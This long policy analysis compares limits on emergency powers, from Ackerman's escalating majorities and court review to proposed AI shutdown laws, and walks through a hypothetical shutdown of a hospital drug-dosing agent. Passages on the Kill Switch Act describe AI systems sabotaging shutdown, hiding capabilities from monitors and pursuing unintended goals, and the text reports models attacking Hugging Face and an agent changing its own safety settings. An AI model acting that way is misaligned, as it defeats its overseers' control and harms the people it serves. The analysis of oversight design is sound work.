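Requiring a larger majority for successive renewals makes an emergency harder to extend over time. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed the best-known version after the attacks of 2001, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Under his plan, the executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for two or three months. After that, the first two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the second 70%, and every later one 80%.

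Suppose a legislature has 100 seats and 65 members support the emergency throughout.

| Period | Votes needed | Result with 65 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| First week | None | The executive acts alone |
| Next two months | 51 | Approved |
| Next two months | 60 | Renewed |
| Next two months | 70 | Lapses |

The power ends a little over four months after it began. If a second attack raised support to 75 before the third vote, the power would survive that vote but lapse two months later, when it would need 80. The government could not declare a new emergency the next day by a bare majority, because the threshold would fall only gradually, on the same timetable.

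Ackerman thinks the rule would also change how politicians behave. A legislator who dislikes the emergency could vote for it at first, when it would pass anyway, and oppose it later without looking weak. A president who expected to need opposition votes in four months would have a reason to use the power gently. The rule would also counteract the bias that Motsenok and colleagues found. If support rose from 59% to 75% merely because a measure was already in force, a simple majority rule would make the measure easier to renew than to adopt, but 75% would still fall short of Ackerman's 80% threshold.

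Section 37 of South Africa's constitution is the main real example. Parliament can extend a 21-day state of emergency once by a simple majority, for up to three months, and each later extension needs 60% of the National Assembly. Because the threshold stays at 60%, 65 supporters in the example above could renew the emergency indefinitely. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, which would have been enough to keep extending an emergency without opposition votes.

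During the pandemic, South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of using section 37. A minister extended it a month at a time, without votes in the Assembly, from June 2020 until April 2022. Section 37's strictness may have pushed officials towards a laxer law, but it may also have done some good, because the disaster law did not let them suspend constitutional rights.

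Poland's constitution has a stricter limit. An emergency can last for 90 days and be extended only once, by up to 60 days. Ackerman warned that a fixed limit invites lawlessness if the danger continues. In 2021 Poland declared an emergency along its border with Belarus. As the emergency was about to end, parliament changed the ordinary border law so that a minister could keep people out of the area.

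Requiring a larger majority for each renewal suits a danger that fades. If AI models became more dangerous every month, 31 of 100 members could block a control once renewal required 70% of the vote, even as the control became more necessary. Ackerman designed the rule for occasional terrorist attacks and admitted that it would not work for constant ones. A legislature that expects a lasting danger would do better to pass an ordinary law, with full debate, before the emergency power runs out.

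### Who declares the emergency?

An official who can both declare an emergency and use the resulting powers may be tempted to declare one needlessly. The Roman Republic separated the two roles. In a crisis the Senate could ask the consuls, its chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator, but a consul could not appoint himself. A dictator served for at most six months and could not be reappointed. According to Ackerman, Rome named about ninety dictators over three centuries and none broke the time limit. The arrangement did not survive the civil wars. Sulla became dictator with no fixed term in 82 BC, after his army had taken Rome.

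Most modern democracies give the second role to the legislature, which works only if the legislature is willing to refuse. Ackerman noted in 2004 that Hungary required a two-thirds vote to declare an emergency. Viktor Orbán's party later won two-thirds of the seats by itself, and in 2020 it voted to let him rule by decree. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found that unlawful declarations were more common where a second chamber had to approve them, which is another reason for caution about relying on legislative approval.

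The body that approves the power also needs to know how officials are using it. Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates for chair, and the majority would choose one. The only similar rule Ackerman found was in Ethiopia, where parliament must set up an inquiry board whenever there is an emergency. In 2017 the board reported that the authorities had detained more than 26,000 people, which made the scale of the arrests public but did not stop them.

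Even approval by a friendly legislature adds a public debate that an executive order lacks. *Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic* treats temporary laws and emergency regulations as the main options for acting quickly, and describes a dramatic increase in temporary laws. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department identified the danger from Anthropic's models, chose the remedy and decided when to end it.

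### The legislative veto and *Chadha*

A legislative veto lets a legislature hand over a power while keeping the right to cancel particular uses of it. From the 1930s, Congress often gave itself this right so that it could cancel a decision without the president's agreement.

The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain, but in 1975 the House of Representatives overturned that decision without debate or a recorded vote. The Court ruled 7 to 2 that the House had in effect made law, which requires both houses to pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. In dissent, Justice Byron White counted nearly 200 statutes that contained a legislative veto.

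The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature. After the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress needed a measure that the president could veto. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the emergency at the Mexican border. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. A president can now keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators.

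Congress could get much the same control by requiring its approval for an emergency to continue. Since 2019, members of both parties have proposed ending national emergencies after 30 days unless both houses vote to extend them. The Court's reasoning does not prevent this, because the power would expire automatically. But Congress has not adopted the change, and a president would have strong reason to veto it.

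### Courts

Judges are reluctant to decide whether an emergency exists, but more willing to decide whether the law allows a particular measure or whether the measure fits the danger.

In December 2004 Britain's highest court considered a law that let ministers detain foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely without trial. Eight of the nine judges accepted or did not dispute that there was an emergency. But seven of those eight ruled that the law was disproportionate and discriminatory, because British suspects could be just as dangerous and the government was not detaining them. Parliament replaced the law three months later with restrictions that could apply to anyone. Three of the four men who bombed London in July 2005 had been born in Britain. The American order of June 2026 also used nationality as a stand-in for danger, and could have been challenged on similar grounds in a British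 court.

The US Supreme Court took the same approach to emergency economic powers in February 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used a 1977 statute to impose tariffs. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that the statute's power to "regulate" imports did not include taxing them. It did not decide whether the emergencies were real. By then the tariffs had been in force for about a year and importers had paid well over $100 billion. Trump immediately announced new tariffs under another law, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

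Courts can be faster when officials have clearly gone beyond the law. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back less than eight weeks later. A ruling that fast would still have come too late for Anthropic, whose models were back in 18 days.

The worst failure was *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave home when the army removed people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. The government confined about 120,000 of them. President Ford formally revoked the order behind the removals in 1976, and Congress compensated the survivors in 1988. In 2018, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the decision was "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

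Ackerman thinks judges usually defer to the government during a crisis and regret it afterwards. That may be tolerable if emergencies are rare, but if they come every few years, judges may still be relying on the last bad decision when the next crisis begins.

The statistical evidence is less clear. Lee Epstein and colleagues studied Supreme Court cases from 1941 to 2001 and found that the Court was less likely to protect individual rights during wars. But this was true mainly of cases unrelated to the war, and they found no such effect in cases about the war itself.

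### Inquiries, reasons, compensation and deletion

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 requires an inquiry after every emergency, with a report to Parliament within 360 days. The government first used the Act in February 2022, for nine days, against protesters who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Banks froze a few hundred accounts without a court order. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, questioned ministers in public and reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal test. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had not, and an appeal court upheld that decision in January 2026.

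The inquiry gave Canadians a detailed account of the decision within a year, although the government refused to publish the legal advice it had relied on. An inquiry comes too late to shorten the emergency it examines. It may make officials more careful next time, but one Canadian case isn't enough to tell. The American procedure for Anthropic's models required no such inquiry.

Publishing the reasons for an emergency measure takes little effort and makes other limits work better. Legislators cannot judge whether to renew a measure, and courts cannot judge whether it fits the danger, without knowing what danger it is meant to reduce. The bulk collection of phone records lasted so long partly because a secret court had approved a very broad reading of Section 215. When Congress reformed the programme in 2015, it required the government to publish that court's most important rulings, or at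 least summaries of them. When officials have good reason to withhold details, such as how to jailbreak a model, they can give those details to a court or an opposition-led committee and publish the rest.

Ackerman wants the government to compensate every innocent person it detains in an emergency, partly out of fairness and partly because an agency that has to pay for its mistakes may try harder to avoid them. The law professor Daryl Levinson doubts that it would, because the money comes from taxpayers and officials care more about votes than about the budget. The American payments of 1988, $20,000 to each survivor, came more than forty years too late to influence anyone who had ordered the detentions. Full compensation for a mistaken AI shutdown could also run to billions of dollars and deter officials from ordering a justified one. A government might instead pay only when a court found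 that officials had no reasonable basis for the order.

Requiring governments to delete data can work if someone has the power to enforce it. In June 2020 Norway's data-protection authority objected that the national contact-tracing app was too intrusive for a country with so few infections. The public-health institute suspended the app and deleted the data it had collected. Britain removed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles of people without convictions from its police database after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that keeping them indefinitely was unlawful.

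It is safer not to collect the data in one place. Apple and Google designed a contact-tracing system that kept records of encounters on people's own phones and discarded them after about two weeks. Unlike Singapore's system, it had no central database for police to search later. This approach is harder to apply to monitoring large data centres, because the monitoring is meant to tell the government who is using them.

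### The case for deferring to the executive

Posner and Vermeule think judges should largely leave emergency policy to the executive. They argue that governments always have to trade some liberty for security, and that an attack shifts the right balance towards security by making it more valuable. The executive is best placed to find the new balance, in their view, because it has secret information and can act quickly. Fear may distort its judgement, but it may distort judges' judgement too, and a court that intervenes is likely to block useful measures as well as bad ones.

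The argument is strongest for the first hours or days. No judge could usefully have reviewed the order that grounded American aircraft on 11 September 2001. Courts also add little when they see only the government's evidence. The secret surveillance court, for example, repeatedly approved the bulk collection of phone records.

But the executive's better information helps only if the executive uses it honestly. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction after researchers found that the government had withheld intelligence reports undermining the army's case. After Snowden's leaks, officials said that surveillance programmes, including the collection of phone records, had helped stop more than 50 terrorist plots. In 2014 a federal oversight board with access to classified files found that the phone records had not made a concrete difference to any investigation of a threat to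 the United States.

Deference to officials also becomes harder to defend as time passes. After three months, the government has had time to gather and explain its evidence, and a legislature or court has had time to examine it. Sunset clauses suit this because they leave officials free to act at the start but require them to justify their powers later.

### Acting openly outside the law

Oren Gross, another legal scholar, worries that any emergency law will gradually corrupt ordinary law. *Chaos and Rules* (2003) suggests that in an extreme case officials should break the law openly, admit it and ask the public to judge them. Legislators could then approve the act, or voters could remove the officials and courts could punish them. The risk of punishment would discourage officials from acting unless they were sure, and the illegal act would not become a precedent.

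Abraham Lincoln came close to this in 1861. He suspended prisoners' right to challenge their detention in court, told Congress what he had done and defended it. But he did not concede that it was illegal, and Congress did not authorise such suspensions until 1863.

Ackerman objects that officials who present breaking the law as a virtue may stir up more fear so that they can keep breaking it. The public may also be too frightened to judge them fairly. Officials may not admit what they did, as when newspapers had to expose President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance. In 2008 Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had helped with the surveillance.

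Gross's approach would suit AI emergencies badly because it works best when officials can take the forbidden action themselves. To shut down a model, they usually need a company to obey them, and its lawyers might tell it to ignore an order that the government admits is illegal. A narrow power prepared in advance would be safer.

### Ranking the devices

The table ranks limits on emergency powers by how strong the evidence is that they work in practice. The order is a judgement, since most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

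| Device | Evidence that it works | Does it need a legislature willing to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause that only the legislature can extend | Fairly strong, but weaker for powers against terrorism | No, the power ends if legislators do nothing |
| Court review | Fairly strong on whether a measure is lawful, weak on whether an emergency exists | No |
| Limits on collecting and keeping data | Moderate, from a few clear cases | No, if a regulator or court can enforce them |
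| Publication of reasons | Moderate, mainly because it helps legislators and courts | Often |
| Approval by a separate body | Mixed, and poor when one party controls both bodies | It needs one willing to refuse |
| Independent inquiry | Limited, and too late for the emergency in question | Yes, to carry out its recommendations |
| Escalating majority | Almost none, because governments have barely tried it | No, a large minority can end the power |
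| Compensation | Very little | Often, to provide the money |
| Legislative veto | Poor in the United States since 1983 | Yes, usually by two-thirds of both houses |
| Duty to review | Poor unless the power also has an end date | Yes |

Even the more effective limits apply only to the law that contains them. South Africa's government used a disaster statute instead of section 37, Poland's government moved its restrictions into border law, and Trump replaced one kind of tariff with another. A legislature that wants a limit to work therefore has to check which other laws would let officials take the same measures.

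## What emergency powers over AI exist or are proposed, and how well are they limited?

The United States has no statute written for shutting down an AI model in an emergency. Officials would have to adapt laws about trade, war production, telephones or electricity, as they did with export law in June 2026. The European Union can order a model off the market, but the procedure is meant for less urgent cases. Members of Congress and California officials have proposed powers designed for AI emergencies, but none has become law.

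### Powers already in force

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It suits a dangerous foreign model better than an American one that fails by accident. Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the Act, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption to block restrictions on the Chinese-owned app TikTok. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answers count as informational materials.

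The Commerce Department used a related power in June 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It let existing customers receive updates for about 100 more days so they could switch to another product, whereas Anthropic's customers had a few hours in June 2026.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders and direct where scarce goods go. Congress designed it to make companies supply things, not to stop their work. But in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to hold back exports of masks and gloves, so officials might try to use it to divert chips or cloud computing from an AI training run. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Act to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

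The Communications Act of 1934 grants broader powers on paper. The president can close radio stations in a national emergency, but can close "wire" facilities, which fibre-optic cables resemble more closely, only during war or the threat of war. Nobody has tested whether a data centre counts as a wire facility. Congress set two useful limits on this power. Control over wire facilities must end within six months after the war or threat ends, and the government must compensate the owners, paying three-quarters of its own estimate at once if they dispute the amount.

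The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it refuses. Before requesting that a company reduce a risk to the whole Union, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern. Although withdrawal is more drastic, the Act requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond, but officials can skip this in urgent cases. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding in place of a withdrawal, putting a settlement like Anthropic's into a formal decision.

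Britain's government rejected a dedicated shutdown power in September 2026. Ministers still have the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations against a threat of serious damage to human welfare, including one that disrupts health services, money or communications. The regulations must be proportionate, and ministers may use them only if existing law is inadequate or too slow. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. These limits may be strict enough to discourage use, as the government did not invoke the Act even for COVID-19.

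China's officials have broader discretion. The national emergency plan sets no deadline for ending a response, and rules from 2023 let regulators suspend a generative AI service that breaks the law. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the State Council restrict communications in a region after a major security incident, and it sets no time limit. Before that law, the authorities cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in July 2009.

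### Cutting off the electricity

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could shut down a rogue AI both quickly and lawfully.

They describe six steps, each with a different party in charge:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, monitors it and detects a problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects it from networks and cancels its credentials.
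3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the building's computers.
5. Network companies cut the building's connections under compulsion.
6. The utility or grid operator cuts its electricity.

The last step is the least precise and the most expensive. It matters when the earlier ones fail, perhaps because a developer fears the commercial or legal consequences of acting, or because people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost. In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system in a known building, where officials would probably want to stay within the law.

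In one example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it and runs it on computers in a rented part of a data centre. The developer's contract governs what the firm may sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted system. The building's owner could switch off the machines but may refuse to do so without a court order, which takes time to get. Ordering the utility to cut power is a weak fallback, partly because backup generators kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

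The nearest federal power over the grid, in place since 2015, lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders to protect the grid from an electronic attack once the president declares a grid emergency in writing. Those orders expire after 15 days unless the president makes a new determination. This power would also be hard to apply to a data centre that posed no threat to the grid, because Congress wrote it to keep electricity flowing.

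Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Their paper examines legal problems in the United States only, and does not cover software controls or international cooperation. A judge might act faster than they expect if two hospitals were already offline. Officials could test this in advance by drafting an application and asking which court would hear it at two in the morning.

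### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the best-known American proposal on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, although the timing of the introduction made the proposal look like a response to the attack. As Kingdon would expect, the event drew attention to a proposal that already existed.

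Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the largest AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users or suspend a particular account. The secretary of homeland security could then order any of these steps after a "covered incident", having consulted the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

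- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill defines as loss of control.

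The last category has no minimum level of harm. If an agent at a bank changed one of its own safety settings without permission, the secretary could order the developer to act even if nobody had lost any money. This allows early intervention, but it leaves one main limit on the secretary's power, the requirement that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

Other dangerous events would fall outside the bill. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* points out that an event identical to the Hugging Face intrusion might not count. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and one of OpenAI's models was unreleased. A newly discovered jailbreak, the reason for the June order against Anthropic, is not a covered incident either.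 The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 was three days old when the government acted, so it might not have met that threshold unless officials counted revenue from earlier models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, could adjust the definitions each year.

The bill has some good safeguards. A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, so the order would not destroy the product or the evidence. The company must also tell users how the order affects them. CISA must consider graduated steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It must also consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

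The bill's procedure for correcting a mistaken order is much weaker. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The order has no expiry date, and the secretary doesn't have to say what would end it. Defying it could cost the company $20 million a day.

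Supporters say the bill fills a gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), said that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their own models. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not endorse the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, whose headline describes him as warning against a kill switch. Reporting would have helped his company, which did not know at first whose model had attacked it, but a shutdown power would have helped only if officials had known which developer to call.

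The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu wants Congress to pass it before new members arrive in January. Otherwise it will lapse with the old Congress and he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will hold the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House.

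### The FRONTIER Act and other proposals

Of the American proposals, the FRONTIER Act limits emergency power most carefully. The bill, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give that power to the commerce secretary. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes two kinds of order in that version. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

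Each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the company meets those conditions or the risk passes. Before a provisional order, the company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. Afterwards, the company can demand a fast hearing, where the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. The power covers models that a company is still developing or uses only internally, which the Kill Switch Act does not. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside experts, who must alert the secretary within 72 hours if they judge that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

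The trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is looser than it sounds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, defines a catastrophic risk much as California's law does, and an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is not close. A secretary could argue that any model able to help with a biological weapon always poses an imminent risk.

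Another clause would make the act the only law federal officials could use to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop them from choosing a law with fewer safeguards. But officials who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign military intelligence, could perhaps still use export controls. Another weakness is that the act defines a frontier model as one trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Regulators can raise this threshold but not lower it, although developers need less computing every year to train an equally capable model.

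In the June 2026 case, the bill would have changed the procedure more than the government's power. The commerce secretary would have had to explain the danger and what Anthropic had to do about it. Anthropic might have had time to train its new classifier before losing any customers. But a provisional order could have lasted 45 days, two and a half times as long as the actual order.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep stricter laws, while the July version would have barred new state rules on several subjects. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that there was still no bill text, so the time limits and hearing rights could still change.

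The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on its wording in November. Transformer's comparison of bills, mentioned earlier, reports that the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so few would be in effect if a disaster happened in the first year.

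Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials did nothing, the model would stay unreleased, whereas a model already in use keeps running unless officials invoke an emergency power. This requirement would prevent some emergencies, but it could not by itself deal with a model that became dangerous after officials approved it.

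In October, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill of its own that would restrict government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) gives the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and notes that the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that critics complain this lets technology companies dictate an acceptable body count. The complaint seems unfair if officials could act on the risk of such harm before it happened, and legislators had already written the same numbers into California's law. Still, Anthropic had an interest in a high threshold, because it had lost its two best models for 18 days over a much smaller danger.

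California may act before Congress does. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors. They would also require developers to have plans, checked independently, for shutting down their models. The governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not define an emergency or specify how long an order would last. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law. If it did, a state official could probably stop an OpenAI or Anthropic model for users everywhere, because both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco. Federal officials might then want the same model running to defend a network, and neither proposal specifies whose decision would prevail.

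### Requests without a legal order

Officials can also ask companies to limit their work voluntarily. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

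The agency had a serious reason to ask, and a request is easier to refuse or narrow than an order. But no statute limits how long such a request can last or requires anyone to publish it, and there is no formal decision to challenge in court. The formal equivalent, a US government order to keep a patent application secret, is much better regulated. It normally lasts a year unless officials renew it, and the inventor can seek compensation.

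Companies are also more likely to comply with a request when the official could follow it with an order. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the shutdown of Anthropic's models. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not threaten companies with regulatory action to make them suppress someone else's speech. A developer could try a similar argument, but it would have to prove coercion and be willing to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs.

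The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing this research at all. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause might only keep defenders from learning what attackers will soon discover.

### The powers compared

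In the table, "open" means that the law or proposal does not settle the point. The entries for the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and California's recommendations come from published summaries, and later drafts may fill some of the gaps.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Scope | Duration | Review | Condition for restart | Remedy for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency economic powers | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | President | Transactions with a foreign interest | One year, renewable by the president | Courts | Open | Open |
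| US export controls | National-security concern | Commerce Department | Exports and foreign users | Open | Courts, on narrow grounds | Open | Open |
| US Defense Production Act | Need of national defence | President | Supply of goods and services | While Congress keeps the Act in force | Courts | Open | Legal protection for companies that obey |
| US Communications Act, wires | War or threat of war | President | Communication facilities | Up to six months after the threat ends | Courts, over compensation | End of the threat | Compensation |
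| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | General-purpose models | Open | Company's response, then EU courts | Open, but commitments can replace an order | Courts can annul the decision |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Serious threat that other law cannot meet in time | Ministers | Anything proportionate, with some exceptions | 30 days, or 7 without Parliament's approval | Parliament and courts | Expiry | Open |
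| China's emergency plan | Graded emergency | Authority in charge | Very broad | Open | Open | Threat under control | Compensation for damaged property |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security | Released models of the largest companies | Open | Secretary, then appeals court | Open | Open |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Frontier models, including unreleased ones | 45 or 90 days, renewable | Fast hearing, then courts | Stated in each order | Open |
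| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Frontier models | Open | "Due process" | Open | Open |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Federal regulator | Advanced models | Until approval | Open | Approval | Open |
| California's recommendations | "Emergency" | State | AI models | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Informal request | None | Any official | Whatever the official asks for | Open | None | Official's agreement | None |

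Only the old laws on communications and requisitioned property clearly promise compensation to people who suffer losses from an emergency measure (last column). None of the AI proposals is known to offer it, even when officials had no reasonable basis for an order.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the limits that have worked best, because its orders expire and have a test for lifting them. But the secretary who issues an order can keep renewing it, much as presidents keep renewing the emergency over Iran. It would be impractical for Congress to vote on every order against a single model, but a judge could rule on each one instead. Congress could save its votes for the emergency power itself, which has no end date in the Kill Switch Act or in the July summary of the FRONTIER Act.

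### Preparation before the first order

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects to the new proposals on practical grounds, arguing that it is easy for a legislature to authorise a shutdown but harder to establish what evidence justifies one and whether anyone has ever tried the procedure.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman, Wu and colleagues, applies methods from other kinds of emergency to AI. It covers how to detect a loss of control, whom to alert and how to contain the system. Colgan and colleagues, who use the report's definition of loss of control, add that misuse and ordinary breakdowns differ from it because in those cases there is an owner whom officials can order to act.

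Governments already run limited exercises. In June 2024 CISA brought together more than 50 experts from agencies and companies to rehearse an AI security incident. A useful drill for a shutdown power would be smaller and more frequent. Officials could telephone a developer without warning and ask it to disable one function on a test copy of a model, so that nobody lost service. They would then measure how long it took to find someone with authority and to confirm that the function had stopped. They could also check whether the order reached companies that had adapted the model, since the developer may be unable to control them.

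Incident reports would supply realistic scenarios for the drills. The drills should also include near misses, because a function that failed to switch off in a harmless case might fail again in a serious one.

### A sample order from first hour to final report

Suppose 900 hospitals use an AI agent to adjust patients' drug orders. The agent runs on a general-purpose model that millions of people use for other work. At nine o'clock one Monday, its developer learns that the agent has greatly increased doses at three hospitals and that two patients have died. Nobody knows whether an intruder or the agent is responsible. Suppose the law combines the FRONTIER Act's requirements for reasons and hearings with the Kill Switch Act's graduated steps, and sets shorter deadlines than either.

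In the first hour, the developer calls a duty officer at a number both sides tested in the last drill. OpenAI's email to the Australian government about the Medicare breach went unread for about 36 hours. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for a report, which is far too long when patients are dying.

The officer orders the developer to stop the agent from changing drug orders in all 900 hospitals. Doctors can still use it to look up records, and pharmacists take over the dosing decisions, following a backup plan the hospitals have practised. The underlying model keeps running for everyone else, whereas the June order against Anthropic ended up cutting off every user.

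A narrow order also has to work. After the first 737 MAX crash, the American regulator relied on new instructions for pilots, and a second aircraft crashed. So by ten o'clock, hospital staff test the order by trying to make the agent change a dummy patient's dose. If any attempt succeeds, the officer suspends the whole agent, and if that fails too, the officer suspends the model.

Before changing anything, the developer copies the agent's logs, its messages and the exact version of the model. OpenAI's staff wiped their agents' message board before they recognised what it was. But copying should not delay the order. If it took twenty minutes, another patient might receive a fatal dose in that time.

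**The first three days.** By Monday evening, officials publish their reasons, withholding only details that would help an attacker. Anthropic says it received a 90-minute deadline with no explanation. The hospital order expires on Thursday morning unless an independent team has examined the evidence and officials then make a new written finding.

The team includes a pharmacist and engineers who work for neither the developer nor the agency that issued the order, whereas most of the public evidence in the Fable 5 case came from Anthropic. The team finds that the agent confuses micrograms with milligrams in records from one supplier's software, which 60 of the hospitals use. Officials therefore lift the order for the other 840 hospitals and renew it for those 60 until the fourteenth day.

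If the team had found no cause by Thursday, officials could have renewed the whole order for the same period, but they would have had to state what they still didn't know. A short expiry should force officials to make a decision without automatically restarting a dangerous system.

On day seven, officials publish the restart test. A repaired agent must process 10,000 old drug orders without a unit error. The independent team chooses the orders and keeps them secret so that the developer can't train the agent on them.

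An agent could pass this test and still make unit errors every day. When a test produces no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate, with 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of trials. For 10,000 trials, that is 0.03%. If each of the 60 hospitals makes 500 dose changes a day, or 30,000 in total, the agent could make up to nine unit errors a day. Officials therefore need a further safeguard before they let it work alone.

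On day ten, a judge who can see the secret evidence holds a hearing. The government must show that the order still fits the danger and hand over any evidence against its own case, which it failed to do in *Korematsu*. A hearing by day ten would have come in time for Anthropic. The judge upholds the order for the 60 hospitals but lets them use the agent to suggest doses, as long as it cannot enter them itself.

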